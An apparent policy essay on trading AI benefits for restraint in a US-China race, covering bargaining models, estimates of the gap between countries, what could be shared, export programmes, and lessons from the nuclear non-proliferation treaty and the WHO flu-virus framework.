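In the next version of the model, the follower cannot see the leader's discoveries, so it cannot demand an old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader hands one over on a fixed schedule, which means bad luck can end the deal. Suppose the leader has a 25% chance of a discovery each period and must share one every four periods. It has a 32% chance of finding nothing in any four periods, and about a 3% chance of this happening three times in a row. A leader that began two discoveries ahead would then have nothing left to hand over. The follower could not tell bad luck from cheating, and the race would begin again. Even so, some agreements of this kind are worth keeping for both sides.

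These results are encouraging, but in each version only one side is unsure about the other, whereas the United States and China would both be unsure. Stafford and Trager also argue that a leader can hide its progress only by not making money from it, and that a follower could not cheat on a large scale without hiring and buying that others would notice. The argument about the leader has grown weaker since 2022, because a laboratory can now profit from an unreleased model by using it to do AI research, without any customer seeing it.

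### A deal that does not stop the leader

The trade's largest limit as a way to slow the frontier is that the leader keeps doing research. In the main example, transformative AI arrives after 25 periods on average under the deal and after about 23.5 if the two sides race from a gap of two, so the deal delays it by only about 6%. The deal does nearly halve the number of accidents along the way, because only one state is doing research.

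Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader without a rival would be under less pressure to neglect safety. That is plausible, but states in their model cannot choose to be more careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a companion model in which they can. In that model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable follower in a very hostile race may cut corners on safety while still behind, so its restraint would be the most valuable.

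In other models, the leader slows down. In the cautious outcome that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a company that is behind always races, while the company ahead advances a certain distance beyond what safety research can handle, then stops until either safety research or its rival catches up. The leader's pauses slow the frontier, which a deal that binds only the follower barely does.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes a pause in which both countries continue only their safety research and neither gives the other any technology. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because four-fifths of the follower's progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of those remain to be learned as it gets closer. But computing power keeps growing during the pause,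 so the later a secret project started, the faster it could catch up. After two years, it would need less than six months. Eventually the other side would have so little time to respond that the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months.

What the countries share could move that date in either direction. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If both sides instead did more safety research and could verify that the other was doing it, the pause could last 25.5 months. Gan took the main inputs from a scenario rather than from measurements, so the dates are only illustrations. They do suggest that giving a rival computing power during a mutual pause would be a bad idea, though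 Stafford and Trager's trade might treat it as one more thing to offer.

Stafford and Trager's model also has only two players. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. Beijing would have to restrain all of its companies, since any one of them could keep chasing the American leaders if the others stopped. A deal with China would also leave the leading American companies racing each other.

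The model also assumes that both sides can count discoveries, which nobody can do with real research. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose agreed milestones on a schedule. A cut-off date would be easier to write into a treaty. It would also keep the gap steady in months, but one month of research may produce far more progress than another.

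### Where the United States and China stand

Most recent estimates put the best Chinese models three to nine months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a broad index on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), had reached a level that a public American model first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Neither the Epoch AI figure nor the Mozilla figure directly measures the gap between countries, though China makes the strongest open-weight models.

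Government testers tend to find larger gaps. CAISI, the American testing centre, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. In Britain, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put that model and another Chinese one four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. The gap may since have begun to widen again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts it at up to nine months, citing chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

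The size of the measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably more accurate. Percentage scores are even harder to compare. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3%. But Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a British and American test of cyberattack ability in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. A government that cares most about military uses may therefore see a much wider gap than one that looks at general ability.

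None of these estimates shows which row of the first table applies, because the length of a period is unknown. At a 40% chance per period, a discovery takes two and a half periods on average. If a period is a month, a gap of three months is about one discovery, five months is two and eight months is three. The estimates would then cover every outcome in the table, from the follower defecting to both cooperating to the leader defecting. If a period is three months, all the estimates come to roughly one discovery or less, and China would rather race. The data do not favour either period length. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the public one.

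The trade also depends on the leader's ability to withhold its technology. If a follower gets most of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, as Gan assumes, it already receives much of what the deal would offer. The United States would then have to offer something that does not spread on its own, or first make its discoveries harder to copy.

The two governments' behaviour is ambiguous evidence of whether the gap between them would allow a deal. The United States tightened its chip controls in November and has offered China no AI technology. A leader so far ahead that it saw no need for a deal would behave this way, but so would one that feared being overtaken and distrusted its rival. In the first case, the controls make a deal less likely by widening a gap that is already too large. In the second, they might eventually put China far enough behind to accept one. A private offer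 would help to distinguish the cases. China's refusal of generous terms would suggest that it still hoped to win, while a US refusal to make an offer even with good monitoring would suggest that it did not fear losing.

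## Choosing what to share and with whom

When a government chooses what to offer a rival to slow the AI race, the most important considerations are whether it can withdraw the benefit later and how much the benefit would help the rival build its own frontier AI. A benefit that the government can withdraw helps enforce the rival's promise, because a rival that cheats will lose it, but it does little to ease a fear of domination.

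| Benefit | What the recipient can do with it | Can the giver withdraw it? | Help to a rival catching up | Possible misuse | How it could slow a race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profits or equity | Buy anything | Payments, yes; shares, only by seizing them | Small, unless spent on AI | Corruption | Narrows the gap between winning and losing; pays for restraint |
| Access to finished models | Use them and build products on them | Yes, at once | Moderate | Cyberattacks or weapons research, though the provider can monitor and block users | Pays for restraint; gives others a reason to defend safety rules |
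| Rented computing power | Run or train models | Yes, at once | Large if it allows training | Hidden training of dangerous models | Same as access |
| Delivered chips | Run or train models unobserved | No, but it can stop new deliveries | Very large | Same, with less chance of detection | Eases fear of domination |
| Model weights | Run, alter and keep the model | No | Large if better than the rival's own | Any use, with safeguards removed | Eases fear of domination |
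| Training know-how | Build models, given chips and engineers | No | Very large | Building dangerous models | Eases fear of domination |
| Safety research | Make its own systems safer | No | Usually small | Little | Reduces fear of a rival's unsafe system |

### Money, access and computing power

Money is the most flexible benefit because the recipient can spend it on anything from hospitals to chips. Equity, meaning shares in AI companies, has an advantage over a promise to pay because the recipient owns it before anyone knows who will win. Suppose an American and a Chinese public fund each held 20% of the other country's leading developers. If the losing country's companies earned nothing, its fund would still receive a fifth of the winning companies' profits, and the financial gap between the two countries would shrink from 100% to 60% of those profits. The winner's government could freeze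 or seize the shares, but that would be a more conspicuous breach than failing to send a payment.

How the fund gets its shares also matters. If it buys newly issued ones, the company can spend the money on faster development. Clare and colleagues count such investment as a benefit because they are thinking about spreading wealth, but it would be a flaw in an agreement to slow a race. To avoid this, existing owners would have to give up some of their shares, and they may resist. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025, it was planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors, according to press reports that Clare and colleagues cite.

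Access to finished models is cheaper to provide and easy to withdraw. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. A subsidy or a lower local price would make a difference there, although some customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the discount.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the US government might use benefit sharing strategically, lists ways to limit what recipients get. The government could offer a narrow model for a field such as healthcare, or a general model one to three generations old. It could also monitor how people use the model or restrict its speed. These limits suit countries far from the frontier better than they suit China, whose best models are only months behind. An American model two generations old might be no better than what Chinese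 laboratories already have. The newest model would be worth more to them, partly because they could train their own models on its answers.

Computing power is scarcer. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. By those figures, giving China a tenth of American capacity would increase China's own by half. Renting out computing power is safer than delivering chips, because the provider can end the service and may be able to detect a customer training a large model. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests allowing only inference, which means running existing models. But laboratories now use their models to do AI research, so inference can also speed up development of the next model.

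### Weights, know-how and safety research

Weights are a model's trained parameters, and whoever has them can run and alter the model without anyone's permission. Sharing them protects a country from losing access to that model, but not to the newer ones it may want a year later. Sharing is also irreversible, so the developer cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be good at designing pathogens.

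Training know-how includes code, model designs and fine-tuning methods. It stays useful for longer than a set of weights because it also helps the recipient build the next model. But it helps little without chips and engineers, so the same documents might be almost useless to a country with one small data centre and extremely valuable to a Chinese laboratory.

Safety research is the easiest benefit to justify sharing with a rival, because the giver is also safer if the rival's systems work as intended. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. But safety research is a weak incentive for restraint, because a threat to withhold it is hard to believe when the giver would suffer too.

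Sharing safety research could also slow a race by removing a reason to hurry. In Tan's example, a laboratory hurries because it thinks its rival's system is less safe. It would lose that reason if it believed that shared research had closed the gap. But some safety research, such as work on getting models to follow complicated instructions, also makes them more capable, and a leader would want to review that work more carefully before sharing it.

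### Rivals, allies and countries without a frontier developer

A rival should get safety research first, then a share of the winner's profits, preferably as equity. The leader could also share products of AI, such as new medicines, which are valuable but don't help much in building the next model. Sharing chips, recent model weights or training know-how would normally be a mistake. The exception is when the leader shares technology in exchange for the rival's restraint, and that deal holds only if the technology keeps the rival close enough to threaten the leader.

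*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that sharing benefits of this kind is unlikely to persuade China to give up frontier AI altogether, because China might fear that the United States would break its word and keep sole control of a powerful technology. The essay therefore distinguishes benefit-sharing from "power-sharing", which changes the balance of power between giver and recipient, for example by giving China a say in how the most advanced American systems are used. The essay is probably right that benefits alone would not secure a permanent halt. Slowing down is a smaller concession, because a country that has only paused keeps its laboratories and can start again if the other side cheats.

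Allies such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are rich enough to buy most of what they want, but they could lose access to the strongest models in a crisis or trade dispute. The best offer for them is a firm right to use those models and to rent computing power. In return, they could enforce export controls, protect the technology from theft and follow common safety rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership in which advanced chips and frontier models would flow to allies.

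Sharing with allies could keep new competitors out of the race. According to the Paris Peace Forum, mid-sized states must either depend on foreign AI or fall behind, but they could avoid both by pooling their resources to build competitive frontier models. A reliable promise of access would give them less reason to do so. But if the alliance also helps the leader pull further ahead, it could alarm the rival and make the lead too large for the two to reach a deal.

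Countries without a frontier developer have no frontier project to slow down, so the purpose of sharing with them is to win their support for safety rules. Advanced chips are often the wrong thing to share, because about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023. Clare and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and with narrow applications for health, farming and public services, which carry little risk. Money would also be useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues for including these countries on grounds of fairness, since everyone bears some of the risk from AI and should therefore share in the benefits.

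### Five difficulties and some replies

Clare and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, intractable, risky, limited by other political goals, or a tool of coercion.

Benefit-sharing would be redundant if markets spread AI's benefits anyway. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), who both work at Google DeepMind, doubt that markets will do enough. They point out that many countries lack the infrastructure to use AI, that companies have neglected products for poorer users, and that AI may itself disrupt markets. They also describe a family of London surgeons who invented the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died for lack of them. They conclude that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, though its developers may deserve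 a larger return than others. They do not insist on any particular method and accept that ordinary sales could sometimes be enough.

That argument concerns what people are owed, not how to slow a race. The objection that sharing is redundant because markets will spread the benefits anyway is weaker still in a race, because companies do not serve rival countries as they serve ordinary customers. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all excluded China from their services. Chinese buyers could not count on being able to buy the best American models, and they would have even less reason to expect it if China lost the race.

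The record of foreign aid supports the worry that sharing is intractable. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 met it in 2023. A government that cannot persuade its voters to give 0.7% to the world's poorest people will struggle to persuade them to give a rival a third of the profits from AI. The rival would know this and trust the promise less. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests building trust through small, reversible steps and having a third party hold valuable assets in escrow until both sides have complied. It notes that these methods may fail once the leader is so powerful that breaking a promise has almost no consequences for it.

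Sharing could also increase risk by helping people misuse AI or by adding competitors. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, therefore defines benefit sharing as the fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". It combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with training, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. The framework is mainly for Global Majority countries, meaning most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so it does not settle what the United States and China should offer each other.

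Technology transfer can conflict with non-proliferation, and the framework's definition does not resolve this. Experts at the workshop behind the framework proposed that governments commit to open-weight models and responsible licences at India's February 2026 AI summit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025). A licence restrains a hospital or university, but it does not stop a criminal who has downloaded the model from misusing it. Openness is therefore a reasonable default for models that would do little harm if misused. For the most capable models, monitored access better fits the framework's safety condition.

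Other political goals limit benefit-sharing most when it matters most. Clare and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI is most important strategically. *Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that generosity can still serve the giver's interests, as the Marshall Plan did when American aid rebuilt Western Europe and strengthened American alliances and markets. But the Marshall Plan helped allies during a rivalry with the Soviet Union, so while it is a good precedent for sharing AI with an ally such as Japan, it is a poor one for sharing with a rival such as China.

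An agreement that begins fairly can still become coercive if recipients come to depend on the giver. Clare and colleagues also describe a leading state that restricts trade in something that would have spread anyway, then offers to lift the restriction as its contribution to an agreement. The United States could do this with its chip controls. Drafters should measure each side's contribution against conditions on an agreed earlier date. Otherwise, both sides will have a reason to impose new restrictions just before the talks.

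Clare and colleagues recommend involving recipients in designing any scheme. Wiaterek and Snoeij look instead for countries with enough bargaining power to insist on their own terms, and suggest India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025. Bargaining power seems the more dependable protection, because a supplier loses money if it cuts off a large customer. Smaller countries could negotiate as a group, or ask for benefits that nobody can withdraw, such as the weights of older models.

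### What states and companies offer in late 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to sell American AI abroad. Each had to offer a complete package, from hardware and data handling to models, security and applications, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). American diplomats will offer foreign buyers a choice of these packages. The sellers get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with individual deals. The Commerce Department is setting up a centre as the main gateway for such exports, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). A separate State Department programme aims to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost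 Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

The tighter chip controls, which came on the same day as the list of exporters, restrict sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and require licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Later that month, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Access to chips thus depends heavily on wealth and political relations, even among countries that are not racing the United States. The US Export-Import Bank, which helps foreign buyers pay for American goods, approved only about $8 million for AI purchases between January 2020 and September 2023.

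The American programme is mainly a way to compete for markets. Buyers get something valuable, and federal financing may make it cheaper, but none of the advantages that Stan lists depends on anyone slowing down or following a safety rule. A Commerce Department official called the effort "a race America has to win" (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). The programme may not change much in that race. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the government to use it as economic statecraft and not to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

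Chinese open-weight models are closer to a gift. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, including its American competitors, without promising restraint in return, and China cannot use a model as a bargaining chip after releasing it to everyone. Such releases also win users and influence for Chinese developers, so it is hard to separate generosity from competition. Their effect on the race is uncertain. If a free model catches up with the leader's public products after about three months, as Raschka's comparison suggests, the leader earns less from being first. In Stafford and Trager's model, lower earnings from ordinary discoveries can make a deal easier to reach. But a laboratory with only three months to recover its costs may hurry to release its next model, and free copies of today's models would not reassure a government that expects transformative AI to give the winner a lasting advantage.

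American companies share their strongest systems more selectively. They exclude some countries, and they can also keep a model for their own research before releasing it, or never release it. These limits reduce misuse and make copying harder. They also increase what a rival expects to lose by coming second, because it cannot assume it will ever be able to buy the winner's best system.

The United Nations' schemes come closest to benefit sharing in the ordinary sense. UN bodies, including the WHO, promote AI applications for health and development, and the Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called for a global AI fund, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note. His call does not oblige anyone to pay into such a fund. National programmes of this kind have been much smaller than the Qatar deal. In 2024, for example, the United States pledged $100 million to expand access to AI and train people in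 developing countries.

With fairly small changes, the American export programme could support a safety agreement. The government could reserve its fastest reviews and cheapest financing for buyers that adopt agreed safety rules, which would give those buyers a reason to defend the rules. The programme would still offer China nothing in exchange for restraint.

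## How the nuclear treaty tied sharing to restraint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, commits most countries to forgo nuclear weapons and offers them help with civilian nuclear energy. It is a closer precedent for slowing an AI race than the agreements on pathogens and seeds, which trade benefits for access to material that countries already have, because it restricts what countries may build. Its members therefore need a way to tell whether a country is building nuclear weapons anyway.

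By 2021, all but five of the world's states had joined the treaty, according to *The Outlook for the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Gibbons, 2021). In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a vast increase in the number of nuclear-armed states within a decade. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The treaty is one reason for this restraint, but many countries also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection.

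### How technology entered the treaty

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to a simple ban on passing nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between five nuclear powers and everyone else. As Stafford and Trager recount, the objectors included several countries that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. They worried about losing economically as well as militarily, and insisted on guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology.

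The superpowers began revising their draft in the second half of 1967, and the UN General Assembly approved the final version in June 1968. Article III requires non-nuclear members to accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but these must "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". Article IV commits all members to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

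In return, non-nuclear members promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them (Carnegie Endowment, 2023). They also open all their peaceful nuclear material to inspection. The nuclear powers promise to disarm eventually, but set no date.

The treaty defines the obligations of non-nuclear members more precisely than those of suppliers. A non-nuclear member that secretly builds a bomb has plainly broken the treaty, but a supplier that sends very little help can claim it sent all it could, because Article IV fixes no amount, price or deadline. A follower asked to stop building frontier AI should want the agreement to specify its benefits as exactly as its obligations.

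### Whether it was a bargain

According to Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, the prevailing interpretation of the treaty is that non-nuclear states gave up weapons in exchange for civilian technology and progress on disarmament. Dane Swango argued in 2014 that this interpretation is wrong, because the United States had not committed itself in 1968 to helping states that renounced the bomb and was willing to share nuclear technology with some states that stayed outside the treaty.

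Others doubt that states needed an offer of technology to renounce nuclear weapons. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), the treaty grew out of a proposal Ireland made at the United Nations in 1958, when the main worry was that the United States would give nuclear weapons to its NATO allies. If each new nuclear power makes everyone less safe, a state has a good reason to renounce the bomb as long as its neighbours do too. FAS's *Fighting Proliferation* concludes that, on this view, a deal over technology is unnecessary.

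Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of technology was essential to winning over the states that had to give something up. Swango's own history, which records that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies said they could not join unless they received something, supports them. The United States may not have meant to induce anyone to sign, but other governments still demanded something in return and got it, at least on paper.

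Swango's observation about outsiders matters more to anyone designing an agreement, because a reactor gives a country no reason to join if it can get the same one without joining. Suppliers closed much of this gap only after 1974, when India, which had never joined the treaty, exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. *Supply to Deny* (Gibbons 2019) finds that most major suppliers then made their help conditional on joining non-proliferation agreements. Its case studies suggest that this worked, and that Egypt, Indonesia and Japan joined partly to get Western technology.

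Italy, Japan and South Korea all ratified the treaty within two years of the Indian test. O'Mahoney (2020) argues that this happened because the test galvanised the treaty's supporters in the United States and Canada. The bargain that people now read into the 1968 text therefore largely reflects what suppliers put into practice several years later.

### Did the help spread the bomb?

Civilian nuclear technology can also bring a country closer to a weapon. Running reactors trains engineers and produces plutonium, and a plant that enriches uranium for fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed, especially if they faced a security threat. Fuhrmann found the link even for help that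 looks harmless, such as training scientists.

Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical aid, the most widely available kind, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*. They found that states were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons if they received aid on the fuel cycle, which covers making reactor fuel and reprocessing it after use.

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) looked only at "sensitive" help, meaning weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Twelve countries received such help between 1945 and 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had the bomb by 2000, compared with six of all other countries. After adjusting for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, Kroenig estimated that sensitive help made a country about eight times as likely to acquire the bomb in a given year. When he compared recipients only with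 similar countries, the estimate was about thirteen times.

Those multiples rest on very few cases, and the result is no longer statistically significant if any two of the three successful recipients are left out. The suppliers were also not always trying to prevent a bomb. France gave Israel a weapon design, and the Soviet Union helped China partly to strengthen it against an American attack. Both did this before the treaty existed, and Pakistan has never joined it. Kroenig's result is good evidence that giving a state the hardest part of a weapon helps it get the bomb, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a treaty member buys a power station.

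On power stations the evidence is more reassuring. Kroenig also tested whether help with building a research or power reactor made a country more likely to get the bomb, and if anything it made this less likely. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, compared countries with and without nuclear energy programmes from 1954 to 2000:

| | Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year |
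|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 0.51% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 0.20% |

The third figure comes from just four weapons programmes, so it is less alarming than it looks. One of the four, Iran's, began while work on the country's power reactor was suspended. After Miller adjusted for wealth and industry, having a nuclear energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by about 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. With so few weapons programmes to study, Miller could not rule out a modest effect from energy programmes, though a large one seems unlikely.

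Miller and Fuhrmann disagree partly because Fuhrmann counted agreements and Miller counted reactors. More than twenty of the countries that signed an agreement about nuclear power never began building a power reactor. Hymans (2011) goes further than either, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hold back a developing country's ability to build weapons.

### The problem of who gets help

All these comparisons are hard to interpret because suppliers don't choose recipients at random. In a separate article, Fuhrmann found that suppliers favour their allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies themselves, other democracies. A country that shares a dangerous enemy with a great power may want a bomb whether or not anyone sells it a reactor. A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian nuclear help. Both patterns would make the help look more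 dangerous than it is.

The treaty can also look more effective than it is because of which states choose to join. Fuhrmann and Kroenig both found that members were less likely to develop nuclear weapons, but a state with no interest in the bomb gives up nothing by joining. Statistical controls can adjust for income and alliances, but hardly for a government's secret intentions.

Gibbons' case studies get around part of this problem by looking at how governments made their decisions. They can show that an offer of technology influenced a decision to join, but not how many of those governments would otherwise have built a bomb, which is the number that matters most for a race. An AI agreement could face the same uncertainty, since many of its members might never have planned to train a frontier model.

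Even so, the studies are reasonably consistent. Sharing enrichment and reprocessing technology is dangerous, but sharing ordinary power reactors under inspection adds little measured risk. The offer of shared technology also brought some states into the treaty that might otherwise have stayed out.

### Lessons for drafting

The treaty bans nuclear explosives but protects peaceful technology, which can include enrichment and reprocessing, so a member can legally come close to building a bomb. Iran used this right to justify its enrichment plants. When suppliers proposed to sell such technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s, the United States had to intervene, and in each case it stopped at least part of the sale or secured tighter safeguards. An AI agreement would work better if it banned a step well before the danger, such as training above a certain scale,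 than if it banned "dangerous AI" and left members to argue later about what that means.

The condition should also be in place from the start. The United States did not require inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities until 1978, and the main group of supplier countries did so only in 1992. Buyers can avoid conditions by turning to a less demanding supplier. Gibbons warns that the treaty will weaken if suppliers who care less about it offer better technology or easier terms. In AI such a supplier already exists, since anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model that is only months behind the best American ones.

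Benefits that need constant renewal give the supplier more leverage. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most of the others would have risked their electricity supply by starting a weapons programme. A country would depend on its supplier in a similar way if it used an AI model running on the supplier's computers rather than a downloaded copy.

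Inspectors need to look beyond what the supplier has shared. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that Iraq could build a bomb by the 1990s only if it got a large foreign reactor. Iraq instead acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War interrupted its work. A country that has promised not to train frontier models could likewise comply at its declared data centres and train them elsewhere.

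The IAEA also has to promote nuclear power, prevent its military use and improve safety. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts notes that it is unclear which of these comes first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would similarly have an international AI agency both share benefits and monitor compliance. An agency that does both can easily stop the benefits when a member cheats. But if people judge it by how much it hands out, it may be slow to report the cheating, so the inspectors should at least answer to someone other than the officials who run the sharing.

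### Why AI is harder to divide

Going from a power reactor to a bomb requires additional facilities, months or years of work, and material that inspectors can weigh. A general-purpose AI model needs no such conversion. The same weights can help a student fix a program and help an engineer build the next frontier model, and the two requests may look much alike.

A provider can reduce misuse by blocking questions about nerve agents, without losing many customers. Blocking help with AI research is much harder, because most of that research is ordinary programming and data analysis. A filter strict enough to stop such help would also block much of what makes the model useful.

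Civilian nuclear power was unusual in being both valuable and reasonably separate from nuclear weapons. Narrow AI systems come closer to this pattern than general ones, since a hospital can use a tumour-detection model for years without getting any nearer to developing frontier AI. But such a model is worth far less to a large country than a general one, so it is a weak incentive to give up frontier development. Finished products of AI, such as medicines, may be the nearest equivalent to civilian nuclear power.

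Another option is to restrict access to hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", which would let countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. Its argument for control is strong because each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

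Limiting access to chips is still a weaker control on AI than limiting access to uranium is on nuclear weapons. No country can build a bomb without enough enriched uranium or plutonium, whereas better algorithms can reduce the number of chips a model needs. The 2024 proposal acknowledges that major algorithmic improvements would weaken its case. China already stays within months of the best American models with far less computing power. Chips that run a hospital's model can also train a new one, so the agreement would still need a way to check how members use their chips.

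### A lead that already existed

In 1968 everyone knew what a nuclear weapon was and which five countries had tested one. The treaty preserved those countries' lead. Other states gave up the chance to catch up with a known weapon, and many had an ally's protection. Nobody has built transformative AI yet, so China would have to concede a race it might still win, when nobody can estimate what winning would be worth.

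Stafford and Trager, who based their model of trading technology for restraint on this case, handle the difference with a simplifying assumption that the leader makes its breakthrough at once. That may be reasonable for explaining the logic of the deal, but it leaves out much of the difficulty of getting a rival to sign. Cleary finds that countries are most likely to give up making nuclear fuel when they consider their relationship with the United States vital and think making fuel would endanger it. South Korea fits that description far better than China does.

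The treaty also has not needed to redefine what it restricts every year, because a bomb design from 1945 would still produce a nuclear weapon today. A list of forbidden AI systems would need regular revision, and each revision would reopen the question of who may have which systems.

The treaty also did little to slow the leading nuclear powers. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their intercontinental missiles almost continuously until the late 1980s, two decades after the General Assembly approved the treaty. The decline that followed coincided with a separate agreement they signed in 1991, which limited each country to about 6,000 deployed warheads and involved no sharing of civilian technology. An AI treaty modeled on the nuclear treaty could keep new countries out of the race while the United States and China kept racing each other.

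## Fixing the terms before a crisis under the WHO pathogen agreements

Late in 2006, Indonesia stopped sending the World Health Organization (WHO) samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that scientists feared could start a pandemic. It withheld them for most of 2007 because countries that supplied viruses had no assurance of getting the vaccines made from them. The dispute led to the WHO's 2011 Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, or PIP Framework, under which companies that receive flu viruses promise a share of their vaccines in return. A loser in the AI race would also depend on a promise made before a crisis to share something that later became scarce and in demand. The PIP Framework is a better guide than the nuclear treaty to whether people will keep such a promise, though a poorer guide to restraint.

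### Why Indonesia refused

*Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) traces Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples to an Australian company that had developed a bird flu vaccine from a strain Indonesia gave the WHO. The WHO also acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified versions of shared viruses without the consent of the countries that supplied them. Drug companies in richer countries received samples from poorer countries for free, and the poorer countries could not afford the resulting products. Experts also warned that poorer countries would get very little vaccine in a pandemic unless production changed a great deal.

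Indonesia claimed the samples as its sovereign property. It borrowed the argument from the Convention on Biological Diversity, a treaty that lets each country set terms for access to its genetic resources. Fidler thinks Indonesia was probably right that no treaty then obliged it to share, but doubts that the convention suits a virus, which countries want to eradicate rather than conserve. The United States replied that the WHO's revised health regulations required countries to share viruses without preconditions. But the regulations mention only "public health information", and it was unclear whether that included virus samples.

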